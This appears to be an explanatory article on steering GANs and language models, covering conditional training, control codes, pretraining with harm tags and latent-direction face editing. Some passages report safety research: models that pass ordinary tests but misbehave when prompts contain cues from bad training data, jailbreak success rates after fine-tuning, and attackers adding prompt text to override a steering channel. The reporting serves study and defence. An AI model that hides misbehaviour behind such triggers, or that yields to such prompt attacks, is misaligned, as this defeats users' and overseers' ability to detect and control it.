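# Controllable GANs and controllable language models: how generated images and text are steered, and what that control offers safety

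## What it means to control a generator

Controllable generation is the branch of machine learning that tries to make trained models produce new images or text with a chosen property, such as a face of a certain age or a sentence in a certain tone. The model is called a generator, and the property is called an attribute. Much of the research concerns two kinds of generator: the generative adversarial network (GAN), which computes an image from a list of random numbers, and the language model, which continues a piece of text. Both learn by imitating a large collection of examples, which includes old and young faces, or kind and cruel sentences, in whatever proportions they were collected. This training does not by itself provide a separate control for age or tone.

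A user who has a GAN's portrait of a dark-haired woman of about thirty, without glasses, might want to see the same woman at seventy. A user who gives a language model the opening words "The potato" might want a cheerful continuation or a gloomy one. The two models work quite differently, although the requests look similar.

### The GAN as a game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the GAN as a contest between two networks. The generator network G turns random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs the probability that x came from the training photographs rather than from G. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares G to a counterfeiter and D to the police. The objective is a minimax one, $\min_G \max_D V$, where the score V adds an average over the training photographs x to an average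 over random inputs z:

$$V = \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\, \log D(x) \;+\; \underset{z}{\text{mean}}\, \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr).$$

The first term is large when D gives real photographs a high probability of being real, and the second is large when D gives generated images a low probability of being real. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. Each step uses a batch of photographs and a batch of random z to compute the gradient (how the objective would change if each weight changed slightly), then adjusts the weights of both networks by a small amount.

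$p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is how common an image x is among the photographs, and $p_{\text{model}}(x)$ is how common it is among G's images. For any fixed G, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x))$. If a kind of face is three times as common among the photographs as among G's images, that discriminator outputs 3/4 for it, and the gradient pushes G towards making more such faces. G never receives the photographs as input, so it learns about faces only through D's gradient, which will matter when the outputs are words.

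If G and D can be any functions, the game has a single solution, in which G reproduces the distribution of the training data and D outputs 1/2 everywhere. Real networks can't represent every function, and Goodfellow knew of no theoretical argument that training them would reach this solution, or that it wouldn't. The most common failure is mode collapse, in which G maps many different inputs to the same image or to close variations of it.

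The list z is called the latent code. In the basic design, the same code always produces the same image, so all the variety in a GAN's output comes from the code. One setting of these numbers produces the image of our thirty-year-old woman, and another may produce the same woman at seventy. But training doesn't assign a meaning to any single number, so a user who wants the older woman has to work out which settings produce her.

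### Language models and their activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

After "The potato", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, perhaps a high one for "is" and a lower one for "chip". The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. It therefore makes a random draw for every token, whereas with a basic GAN it makes only one per image, when it draws the code.

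Each layer of a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as the model turns input tokens into next-token probabilities. The last layer's activations determine those probabilities directly. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, later predictions also draw on stored activations from earlier tokens, so changing those can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Image networks have activations too, but researchers use them far more to control text, because a language model has no single code that fixes the whole output in advance.

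### The control problem

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, state the problem compactly. An ordinary generator learns p(x), the distribution of outputs in general. Control asks for p(x|a), the distribution of outputs that have attribute a. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x).$$

The generator supplies the first factor. The second comes from an attribute scorer, a classifier or other function that measures how strongly an output shows the attribute. Suppose a GAN is twice as likely to produce face A as face B, and an age scorer gives A a 0.1 probability of being over seventy and B a 0.8 probability. Multiplying the two factors gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for A and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for B, so a controlled generator should produce B four times as often as A.

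A scorer can be much smaller than the generator it steers. To steer GPT-2, a language model with 345 million parameters, Dathathri and colleagues used either a hand-picked list of words on a topic, which needs no training, or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. Such simple scorers have a drawback. Steering with a list of science words makes those words more likely, which is only a proxy for making the text about science.

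The crudest way to use a scorer is to generate many outputs and keep the best. If one generated face in twenty looks over seventy, each success takes about twenty draws, and for rarer attributes the method becomes impractical. Dathathri and colleagues used this kind of ranking as a baseline and found that it worked moderately well for some attributes and poorly for others. Most control methods are ways to sample from p(x|a) while discarding fewer outputs.

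### Three demands

In practice, people want more from a control than a sample from p(x|a). In *AttDiff-GAN*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the aim of face editing as changing the target attribute while preserving the unrelated content and the fidelity of the image.

An output can easily satisfy one of the first two without the other. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a request for advice on growing tomatoes, answered with "Tomatoes need sun water good grow." The answer is on topic but ungrammatical. They also count helpfulness as part of quality. A model that replies "I can't answer" to an insulting remark about a child avoids harm but isn't helpful.

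The formula does not include the third demand, that everything else stay fixed. If seventy-year-olds in the training photographs wear glasses more often than thirty-year-olds do, then faithful draws from p(x|a) will show glasses more often at seventy too, and a new draw will almost certainly show a different woman. Keeping everything else fixed only makes sense relative to a particular starting output. The portrait example has one, but it is less clear what the starting point would be for the sentence, since two runs of a language model on the same prompt usually differ anyway. Liang and colleagues accordingly list only two demands for text, the control condition and quality, though they also mention leaving the text's other semantic aspects intact in their formal account.

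The third demand is applied loosely in text, as samples about potatoes from Dathathri and colleagues show. Without control, GPT-2 wrote in one sample about potatoes and cauliflower being in season. Steered toward a negative tone, it wrote "The potato is a pretty bad idea" and went on to obesity and death. Steered toward a positive tone, it wrote "The potato chip recipe you asked for!" and then reminisced about the family's cooking. The tone changed as requested, but so did the subject, genre and speaker, and a face editor that made comparable unrequested changes would be useless.

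### Control, capability and alignment

Capability is what a model can produce at all. Liang and colleagues treat controllability, which concerns how a model presents what it knows, as separate from capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. This separation is useful but slightly overstated, because capability limits control. The formula for p(x|a) multiplies by p(x), so if the generator gives an output zero probability, no scorer can raise it.

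Mode collapse, in which a generator leaves out some kinds of image in its training data, is an example of this. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small GANs on a benchmark dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With the classic objective and two stabilising penalties, the GAN produced only 693 of the kinds. With a modified objective, in which D judges each generated image relative to a real one, it produced all 1,000. A user who asked the first model for one of the missing 307 kinds would have blamed the control for the generator's failure.

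Alignment is about whether a model's behaviour serves the purposes that its makers or users intend. Good control makes a model easier for anyone to direct, whatever their purpose. Dathathri and colleagues used the gradient of a toxicity classifier to reduce toxic output, and reversing the gradient's sign would, in principle, increase it. A face GAN can be highly controllable although the question of its alignment hardly arises, and a language model can behave well by default but still give its user poor control over tone.

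### From pictures to text

The idea of steering a finished generator with a separate scorer reached language models from image generation. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, joined two networks. One was an image generator G, which they trained partly by the GAN game and partly to rebuild real photographs from compressed features. The other was a replaceable "condition" network C, such as an ordinary image classifier. To get a picture of a chosen class c, they started from some code h and repeatedly changed it. One version of the update is

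$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(h_t) - h_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log C_c(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + \text{noise}.$$

The middle term steers the image by changing the code h, while G's weights stay fixed throughout. The program computes the image G(h), feeds it to the classifier, and follows the gradient back through the image to h to find which small change would make the classifier more confident of class c. The ε₁ term pulls h back towards typical codes, using a second trained network, R, that cleans up noisy codes. The noise keeps the search moving, so repeated runs give different pictures.

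The pull towards typical codes helps prevent "fooling" images, which a classifier rates with great confidence but no person can recognise. Earlier methods that followed a classifier's gradient without this restraint often produced them. Of the three demands, the steering term serves the attribute and the restraint serves quality, but no term protects everything else. Steering our portrait's code with an age classifier should make the woman look closer to seventy, but it may also make her look like a different person.

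Nguyen and colleagues generated images at 227 by 227 pixels for all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. The method is called "plug and play" because the condition network can be swapped. With an image-captioning network, the system generated pictures from written descriptions. With a classifier of places, an earlier version generated ballrooms and jail cells, although G's training data, ImageNet, did not include such scenes. Ordinary sampling can therefore understate what a generator can produce when it is controlled. Goodfellow considered the method a dramatic advance in the diversity of high-resolution images, but also complicated and poorly understood. Without the GAN part of the training, the pictures were not convincing.

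Three years later, Dathathri and colleagues applied the idea to text and kept the name. Jason Yosinski co-wrote both papers. Their Plug and Play Language Model uses a scorer's gradient to nudge a language model's activations as it generates text. Adjusting activations rather than words avoids a problem that had already caused a more direct attempt to borrow from image generation to fail.

### Why text GANs did not take over

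The more direct way to apply GANs to text was to train the text generator itself as one. This requires the discriminator's gradient to pass through the output into the generator. In an image GAN, the gradient may indicate that a pixel should be slightly darker, and the generator's weights can shift to darken it. A language model, however, chooses each token from a list. A token such as "potato" can't be adjusted slightly, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient can't pass back through it to the generator.

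Goodfellow listed three ways around this problem. The first treats the discriminator's output as a reward and estimates the gradient by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. The second replaces the hard choice of token with a smooth approximation. The third has the generator produce continuous vectors, which are then decoded into words. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, sorts later text GANs into much the same three groups.

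None of them caught on as image GANs had. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) points to a flaw in the early evidence for them. Researchers compared models by how probable their samples were under a reference model, which ignored diversity, so a generator that repeated one good sentence could have scored well. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) argues that language models don't need an adversary, which is probably the more basic reason. GANs were attractive for images largely because they don't need an explicit probability for each image, which is hard to compute for many image models. A language model can compute the probability of a text by multiplying its next-token probabilities, so it can train directly on real text by making that text more likely.

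### Where GANs stand in 2026

GANs have since lost their lead in images as well. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, write that diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have replaced GANs as the dominant approach to high-fidelity synthesis. They credit diffusion with stable training, broad coverage of the data without severe mode collapse, and flexible conditioning, which means training the model with the desired attribute as an extra input. But diffusion is slower. A GAN needs one pass through its network, while the original diffusion model needed 1,000 and standard samplers still need tens. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, also conclude that GANs are no longer among the best at following prompts, but remain the method of choice where single-pass speed and fine control through the latent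 code matter more.

GANs' speed advantage is weaker than it was. Researchers usually measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined a GAN with a flow model, a close relative of diffusion. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, they reached an FID of 2.38 in a single pass, and 1.94 with a much deeper network. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) then reported 1.29, also in one pass, with a non-GAN method.

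Discriminators are now also used with GANs' rivals, diffusion and flow models. Mao and colleagues review methods that use a discriminator to compress a slow diffusion model into a fast one. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, used a discriminator to improve flow models that were already trained. This cut one model's FID from 8.26 to 3.63 in plain sampling, and by less, from 2.06 to 1.53, with the usual sampling aids.

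Pure GANs are still improving too. R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues built on their modified objective, beat StyleGAN2 on 256-pixel faces, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78. The parts of StyleGAN2 they removed included those its designers had added to make images easier to manipulate. FID does not measure how well users can edit a face, so a better score is weak evidence of better control.

GANs have held on best in face generation, but even there *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic face datasets, finds a clear move to diffusion models. Botti (2025), in *SISMA*, describes GANs as far faster and diffusion models as more versatile, with higher-quality output. *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (2026) still counts both among the mainstream face generators whose output a detector must catch.

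A diffusion model can follow a written prompt well and still struggle to make a particular woman look older without changing her in other ways. So Mao and colleagues can list flexible conditioning among the strengths of diffusion even though Huang and colleagues find that diffusion-based face editors, like GAN editors that rely on directions in the code, tend to change other attributes along with the intended one. In Huang and colleagues' AttDiff-GAN, an adversarially trained network edits the face's features and a diffusion model then generates the image. On a standard set of celebrity portraits, it changed the target attributes more accurately than earlier editors and preserved more of the rest.

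## Conditioning on a label during training

The most direct way to get a generator for p(x|a) is to train one. Conditioning means giving the generator the attribute a as an extra input throughout training, so that it learns to produce different outputs for different values of a. Each training example is a pair, such as a photograph and the sitter's age, or a sentence and its tone. After training, the user enters a value of a and needs no separate scorer or search through latent codes. However, someone has to choose the attributes and label the data before training starts.

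### The label in the GAN game

Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, made the simplest possible change to the GAN. They fed the label a to both networks, which turns the score into

$$V = \underset{(x,a)}{\text{mean}}\, \log D(x,a) \;+\; \underset{z,a}{\text{mean}}\, \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z,a),a)\bigr).$$

The discriminator D and the generator G both need the label. If D received only the image, G could produce a realistic handwritten 3 when given the label "7", and D would accept it. Because D receives the image and label together, and the training data contain no 3s labelled "7", it can classify that pair as fake. G therefore has to use the label to produce images that D accepts, as *Bidirectional Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) explains.

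Mirza and Osindero tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network generated the digits they asked for, but it scored only 132 on a rough measure of how well its samples matched the test images, against 225 for a GAN without labels. They presented the result as a proof of concept.

The auxiliary-classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, takes the label away from the discriminator and makes it guess. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gave D two outputs, one for whether the image is real and one for its class. The two parts of the objective are

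$$L_S = \text{mean}\log P(\text{real} \mid \text{photograph}) + \text{mean}\log P(\text{fake} \mid \text{generated image}),$$
$$L_C = \text{mean}\log P(\text{true class} \mid \text{photograph}) + \text{mean}\log P(\text{requested class} \mid \text{generated image}).$$

Training adjusts D to maximise $L_S + L_C$ and G to maximise $L_C - L_S$. The two objectives oppose each other on realism, but both increase when D correctly identifies the class of a generated image.

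Odena and colleagues generated 128-pixel images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Quality fell as they added classes to one model, so they trained 100 models of ten classes each. Even then, an independent image classifier recognised the requested class in only 10.1% of the samples, compared with 81% of real photographs at the same resolution. They also reported that 84.7% of the classes had diversity comparable to real data, but they used a lenient standard, under which a class passed if its images varied more than those of the least varied real class.

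### Controllable GAN and its third player

In *Controllable Generative Adversarial Network*, Lee and Seok (2017) reported that on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 on-or-off labels, a conditional GAN responded to "smiling" or "bangs" but hardly at all to "arched eyebrows" or "big lips". They attributed this to the discriminator having to judge both realism and fit to the label. When a feature is rare among the photographs, the discriminator is more likely to call an image that shows it fake, and the generator learns to leave the feature out.

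Their ControlGAN splits the job between two networks, so that the game has three players. The discriminator D judges only realism. A classifier C, trained on real photographs, judges only the labels, and G has to satisfy both. Each network minimises its own loss:

$$\begin{aligned}
C:&\quad L_C(a, x)\\
D:&\quad \alpha\, L_D(1, D(x)) + (1-\alpha)\, L_D(0, D(G(z,a)))\\
G:&\quad \gamma_t\, L_C(a, G(z,a)) + L_D(1, D(G(z,a)))
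\end{aligned}$$

$L_C$ is small when C predicts an image's labels correctly, and $L_D$ is small when D's output is close to the target, 1 for real or 0 for fake. The constant α, which Lee and Seok set to 0.5, controls the relative weight of real and generated images in D's training. ControlGAN's classifier is a separate network that Lee and Seok trained first and then froze, whereas AC-GAN's classifier is part of the discriminator.

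The weight $\gamma_t$ determines how much G attends to the label, and it adjusts itself at every step t:

$$\gamma_t = \gamma_{t-1} + r\,\bigl[L_C(a, G(z,a)) - E \cdot L_C(a, x)\bigr].$$

The balancing parameter E is the target ratio between the classifier's loss on generated images and its loss on real ones. If the loss on real photographs is 0.4 and E is 0.5, the target loss on generated images is 0.2. When their actual loss is 0.3, the bracket is positive and γ rises, which pushes G harder towards recognisable labels until the loss reaches 0.2. With E at 1, generated faces should be as easy to label as real ones. Lee and Seok found that setting E to 0.05, which requires generated faces to be far easier to label, made "pale skin" produce a pallor that real photographs rarely or never show.

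Their sample faces follow the fine labels more visibly than a conditional GAN's, but the comparison was made only by looking at those samples, without measuring a success rate for any label.

### Setting an age instead of shifting it

An on-or-off label for "old" won't make the woman in our portrait exactly seventy. In *GAN-Control*, Shoshan, Bhonker and colleagues (2021) distinguish relative control, such as making a face older or turning it further left, from explicit control, such as producing a forty-year-old face turned by 30 degrees. Their method provides explicit control in two phases.

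In the first phase they train a GAN whose latent code has separate sections for identity, pose, expression, age, lighting and hair colour, plus one for everything else. Every training batch includes pairs of codes that share exactly one section. An existing network, such as an age estimator or a face recogniser, measures the distance $d_k$ between two images in attribute k. Apart from a scaling constant, the pair then adds this penalty to the usual GAN loss:

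$$\max(d_k - \tau_k^{+},\, 0)\ \text{ if they share section } k, \qquad \max(\tau_k^{-} - d_k,\, 0)\ \text{ if they do not.}$$

The thresholds τ set how similar in age two images with the same age section must look, however much else differs, and how different in age two images with different age sections must look. In the second phase, the researchers generate many faces, use the age estimator to label each one, and train a small network to turn a number of years into a suitable age section. The label is used only in this phase, but the first phase has already reserved a section of the code for age.

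Shoshan and colleagues then requested ages and poses that occur in real photographs. The generated faces missed the requested values by 2.02 years and 2.29 degrees on average, whereas two random photographs differ by about 17 years and 24 degrees. A predictor estimated the age and pose in each image, so the errors don't measure how old the faces look to people.

The method also preserved identity well. On a face recogniser's distance scale, two images with the same identity section but different pose, lighting and expression were 0.68 apart. Also changing the age section raised the distance only to 0.75, while unrelated faces were 1.9 apart. Adding the controls reduced image quality somewhat, raising the FID from 3.32 to 5.72.

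### Control codes in text

Conditioning is simpler for a language model, which needs no discriminator. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, put a control code c in front of each training text and trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters in the ordinary way. The probability of a text becomes

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c).$$

Keskar and colleagues based the codes on the source of each text, which took almost no work. Wikipedia articles got one code, product reviews another, and posts from each of 45 Reddit forums their own. The model lowers its training loss by learning which words tend to follow which code. Given the opening "A knife" and the code for horror, it wrote about a scream and a spider. Given the same opening and the code for reviews, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well."

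Web addresses also worked as codes. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model generated an article about Bush and Blair when the address was dated 2007, Obama and Cameron when it was dated 2014, and Trump and May when it was dated 2018.

Users can choose only from the codes used in training. Dathathri and colleagues wanted to compare CTRL with their own method on seven topics, but they found no match among CTRL's roughly fifty codes for two of them, the military and space. Adding a code after training would require further training on labelled text.

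### Tagging bad text instead of deleting it

A code can also record whether a text is good. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence of their training text with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on both kinds of sentence, then prompted it with the "good" tag to generate text.

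Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. The same classifier assigned the tags and measured the toxicity, so the true improvement may be smaller. Korbak and colleagues ran similar tests on leaks of personal information and on the style of Python code. Deleting the bad documents was competitive in all three tests, but in two of them it damaged the model's general ability more than any other method.

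Tagging from the start also worked better than tagging later. Models leaked personal information at a rate of 0.0013 when trained with tags throughout, and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced tags only for the second half of training. Tagging did not make the models secure. When another language model wrote prompts to provoke bad outputs, the outputs were still getting worse after ten rounds.

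Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a warning token through unsafe passages, at 5% of the positions, and never put it in safe ones. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' "good" tag, this token is one the model learns to predict, so the model can serve as its own attribute scorer. During generation, a search procedure looks one token ahead, discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the warning token, and picks the most probable of the rest.

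Maini and colleagues combined tagging with changes to the training text. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, since fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data is harmless.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
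| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus harm tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model worse, probably because a model that has never seen harmful material hasn't learned how to respond to it. The tags account for the last drop, from 20.0% to about 8%. Introducing them only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, which Maini and colleagues take as proof that tagging has to start early. The comparison is imperfect, because that model had standard pretraining and so apparently lacked the rewritten text too. Still, it counts against schemes that need less compute, such as the one in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tunes a finished model to emit a "red flag" token whenever it produces harmful text or is about to.

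Unlike deleting bad data, tagging it teaches the model p(x|bad) along with p(x|good), so the model can still produce the bad behaviour when given the bad tag. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which models trained on a mixture of bad and benign data passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the bad data. The same happened in several settings after inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model ties the behaviour to the request. Harm tags work in much the same way, although the experiments did not test tags in pretraining.

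### Instructions as free-text labels

Most people now control language models by telling them what to write, which is also a form of conditioning. Developers fine-tune a model on instructions paired with suitable responses, so the instruction takes the place of CTRL's code. Because the instruction is in ordinary language, a user can ask for a combination of subject, tone and style that no one made a code for. Developers usually add training that favours responses people rate highly, so a chat model does more than imitate typical responses to an instruction.

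The weakness of a free-text label is that it arrives through the same channel as everything else the model reads. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a model trained on two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. If no one tells it which source f it should imitate, it has to infer this from the context:

$$p(x_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_f p(x_t \mid \text{context}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{context}).$$

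Whoever writes the context therefore controls the last factor, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit. If f is a separate input, that factor drops out. An instruction in the prompt is an intermediate case, since it is evidence about what to write, but later text can outweigh it.

Castillo and colleagues built a model of about three billion parameters with a separate channel for labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into thousands of more interpretable features, to detect what each stretch of training text was about. They then merged the features into 844 labels, each with a written description. During training, one part of the model receives information about which labels are present or absent in the next stretch of text and passes it to the part that generates text. Information flows only in that direction, so the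 text can't overwrite the labels. If no one sets the labels, the model predicts them.

Researchers tested the separate steering channel by using it to steer the model towards a concept while an automated attacker added text to the prompt to suppress that concept. The model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while two stronger models that received the concept as a plain instruction kept 26% and 19%. But a more ordinary model of similar size, fine-tuned to follow such instructions, kept 85%, so much of the gap doesn't depend on a separate channel. The channel mattered more against an attacker who could optimise the added input mathematically, where the ordinary model kept 33–42% and the model with the channel kept at least 81%. An attacker who could write directly into the network's internals removed most of the steering.

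The new model scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for the ordinary model. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating a small dataset nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

### Ignored labels and lost variety

A generator learns to use a label only as far as the label improves its training score. In Castillo and colleagues' account, a language model without the label can't get its average loss below H(text | context), the uncertainty about the coming text once the context is known. The label lowers this minimum to H(text | context, label), and the difference between the two is the most the model can gain by using the label. Five pages into a horror story, the code for horror adds almost no information beyond the preceding text, so training does little to make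 the model rely on it there. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut up and rejoined their training documents so that earlier text would predict less of what followed. Classifier-free guidance instead strengthens a weak label's effect during generation.

The opposite failure occurs when a classifier enforces the label too strictly. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, traced AC-GAN's loss of variety to a missing term. The part of the generator's loss that comes from the classifier splits into two:

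$$\text{classification loss} = \text{KL}\bigl(Q(a \mid x)\,\|\,C(a \mid x)\bigr) + H_Q(a \mid x).$$

Here Q(a|x) is the true distribution of requested labels given a generated image x, and C(a|x) is the classifier's estimate of it. The first term measures how much these two distributions differ and is zero when they agree. The second measures how ambiguous the generated images are. AC-GAN's training pushes both terms down, so it favours images that could belong to only one class, whereas a faithful generator's images should be as ambiguous as the data.

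Gong and colleagues demonstrated this with digits. Group A held 5,000 ones and 5,000 zeros, and group B held 5,000 twos and 5,000 zeros. A classifier can do no better than a fifty-fifty guess about which group a zero came from, so a zero adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the generator's loss, while a one or a two adds almost nothing. Half of the real images were zeros, but AC-GAN produced fewer zeros as the researchers raised the classifier's weight. They fixed this by adding a second classifier, trained only on generated images, that the generator has to confuse. The share of zeros then stayed close to half at every weight.

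Training AC-GAN's classifier on both real and generated images, as Odena and colleagues did, doesn't remove the bias. According to *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021), even a generator that matched the data perfectly would be pushed away from it.

For faces, this failure produces stereotypes. Many seventy-year-olds could pass for sixty, and an age classifier is most confident about the ones with white hair and deep lines. A generator trained to satisfy that classifier will tend to draw those faces. ControlGAN with a low E is trained to do exactly this. Lee and Seok count its unrealistically pale faces as an advantage because they go beyond the training set, but someone who wanted ordinary pale faces would call them caricatures.

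### Rare and missing combinations

CelebA's 40 binary labels allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, but the dataset has only 202,599 photographs, so almost every combination is missing. The data contain no examples from which to learn p(x|a) for a missing combination, so the output depends on how the network generalises.

Models trained with labels sometimes generalise well to new uses of those labels. Lee and Seok trained ControlGAN with label values of 0 and 1 only, then entered −1 for "smiling" and got frowning or angry faces. Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the code for a politics forum and a French opening, a pairing they had not found in the training data. The model continued the text in French, writing about American immigration policy. These are selected samples, though, and neither paper reports how often such requests fail.

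GAN-Control draws each section of the code independently, so unusual combinations of age, pose and hair colour come up regularly in training. But its discriminator still compares the generated images with real photographs, in which those combinations are rare. This should discourage the generator from producing them, for the same reason that Lee and Seok gave for missing eyebrows.

### What comes along with the label

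Even a perfect conditional generator reproduces more than the attribute its user had in mind, like the glasses that came with age in the portrait example. If b is such a companion property, then

$$p(x \mid a) = \sum_b p(x \mid a, b)\; p(b \mid a).$$

The last factor comes from the data, and a generator that reproduces it has learned its task correctly. A training pair contains a face and the number 70, but doesn't indicate which parts of the face the number describes. GANs trained without labels learn the same correlations, which reappear when people edit images by changing the latent code.

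CTRL has no code for positive or negative sentiment, so Dathathri and colleagues had to use its code for product reviews with a high or low star rating. As a result, a gloomy passage about a potato also tends to sound like a dissatisfied customer's review. Keskar and colleagues acknowledge that the model "only learns correlations between cultural associations and domains" and does not distinguish which associations are true or good.

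A model can also learn to condition on something that no one meant as a label. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three language models on correctly answered multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. Without any note, the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward", and telling two of the models to ignore the note made almost no difference.

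The dependence weakened when the note was less reliable in training. In another test, one of the models followed a misplaced note 94.6% of the time if the note had always been right in training, but only 5.3% of the time if it had been right half the time. The equivalent for faces would be to balance the photographs so that glasses are equally common at every age. Alternatively, developers can make glasses a second label that the user sets, which replaces p(b|a) with the user's choice. Both remedies work only for correlated attributes that someone has noticed and labelled.

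## Latent directions in GAN images

A GAN trained without labels has no input for age, but a user who knew which vector to add to its latent code could make the thirty-year-old woman in the portrait look older without retraining the GAN. Researchers call such a vector a latent direction. Users can therefore wait until after training to choose which attribute to change.

### Finding a direction for age

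Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced InterFaceGAN, a method for finding such directions in a finished face GAN. They applied it to two generators, PGGAN and StyleGAN, whose codes are lists of 512 numbers. For age, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for age with an attribute scorer trained on the labelled CelebA photographs.
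3. Keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The scorer makes most of its mistakes on the middle-aged faces in between.
4. Train a linear support vector machine on 70% of these faces' codes. This standard classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the "old" codes from the "young" ones.
5. Take the vector n that is perpendicular to the boundary, has length 1 and points to the old side.

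The edit is then

$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n,$$

where α sets its strength. The dot product n·z gives a code's signed distance from the boundary. Suppose codes had only two numbers, with n = (0.6, 0.8) and the woman's code at z = (1, −2). Then n·z = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which puts her one unit on the young side. With α = 3 her code becomes (2.8, 0.4), two units on the old side. Shen and colleagues assume that the age score rises in proportion to this distance, so α should work like a slider.

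The method still depends on labels, but they are now in the scorer's training data. The large sample was necessary partly because PGGAN rarely generates a face with glasses.

Shen and colleagues tested whether a flat boundary is good enough by comparing its classifications with the scorer's, first on the high-confidence cases they had held back from training and then on the 480,000 faces they had not selected.

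| Attribute | Agreement on confident cases | Agreement on all samples |
|---|---|---|
| Pose (left or right) | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The lower figures partly reflect the scorer's own errors, since it is unreliable on ambiguous faces. The 80.1% for eyeglasses is especially hard to interpret, because a classifier that labeled every face "no glasses" would also be right most of the time.

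The edits themselves are more convincing. The pose boundary was fitted to two categories, left and right, but moving along its normal vector turns the head smoothly, even into near-profile views that were rare in the training photographs. The researchers also labelled 4,000 flawed images by hand and found a direction for image quality, which they used to repair other flawed faces.

### Where the slider stops working

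Moving a code too far from the boundary produces an image of a different person. Shen and colleagues put the limit at about 5 units. For a randomly drawn code, the signed distance from the boundary, n·z, follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one code in a million lies beyond that limit. The generator therefore almost never received such codes in training.

Even ordinary edits alter identity somewhat. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, used a face recogniser to compare faces before and after editing, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1. In PGGAN, age edits scored 0.53 and smile edits scored 0.24. Age edits scored 0.28 in StyleGAN when the researchers edited a second, internal code that StyleGAN computes from z.

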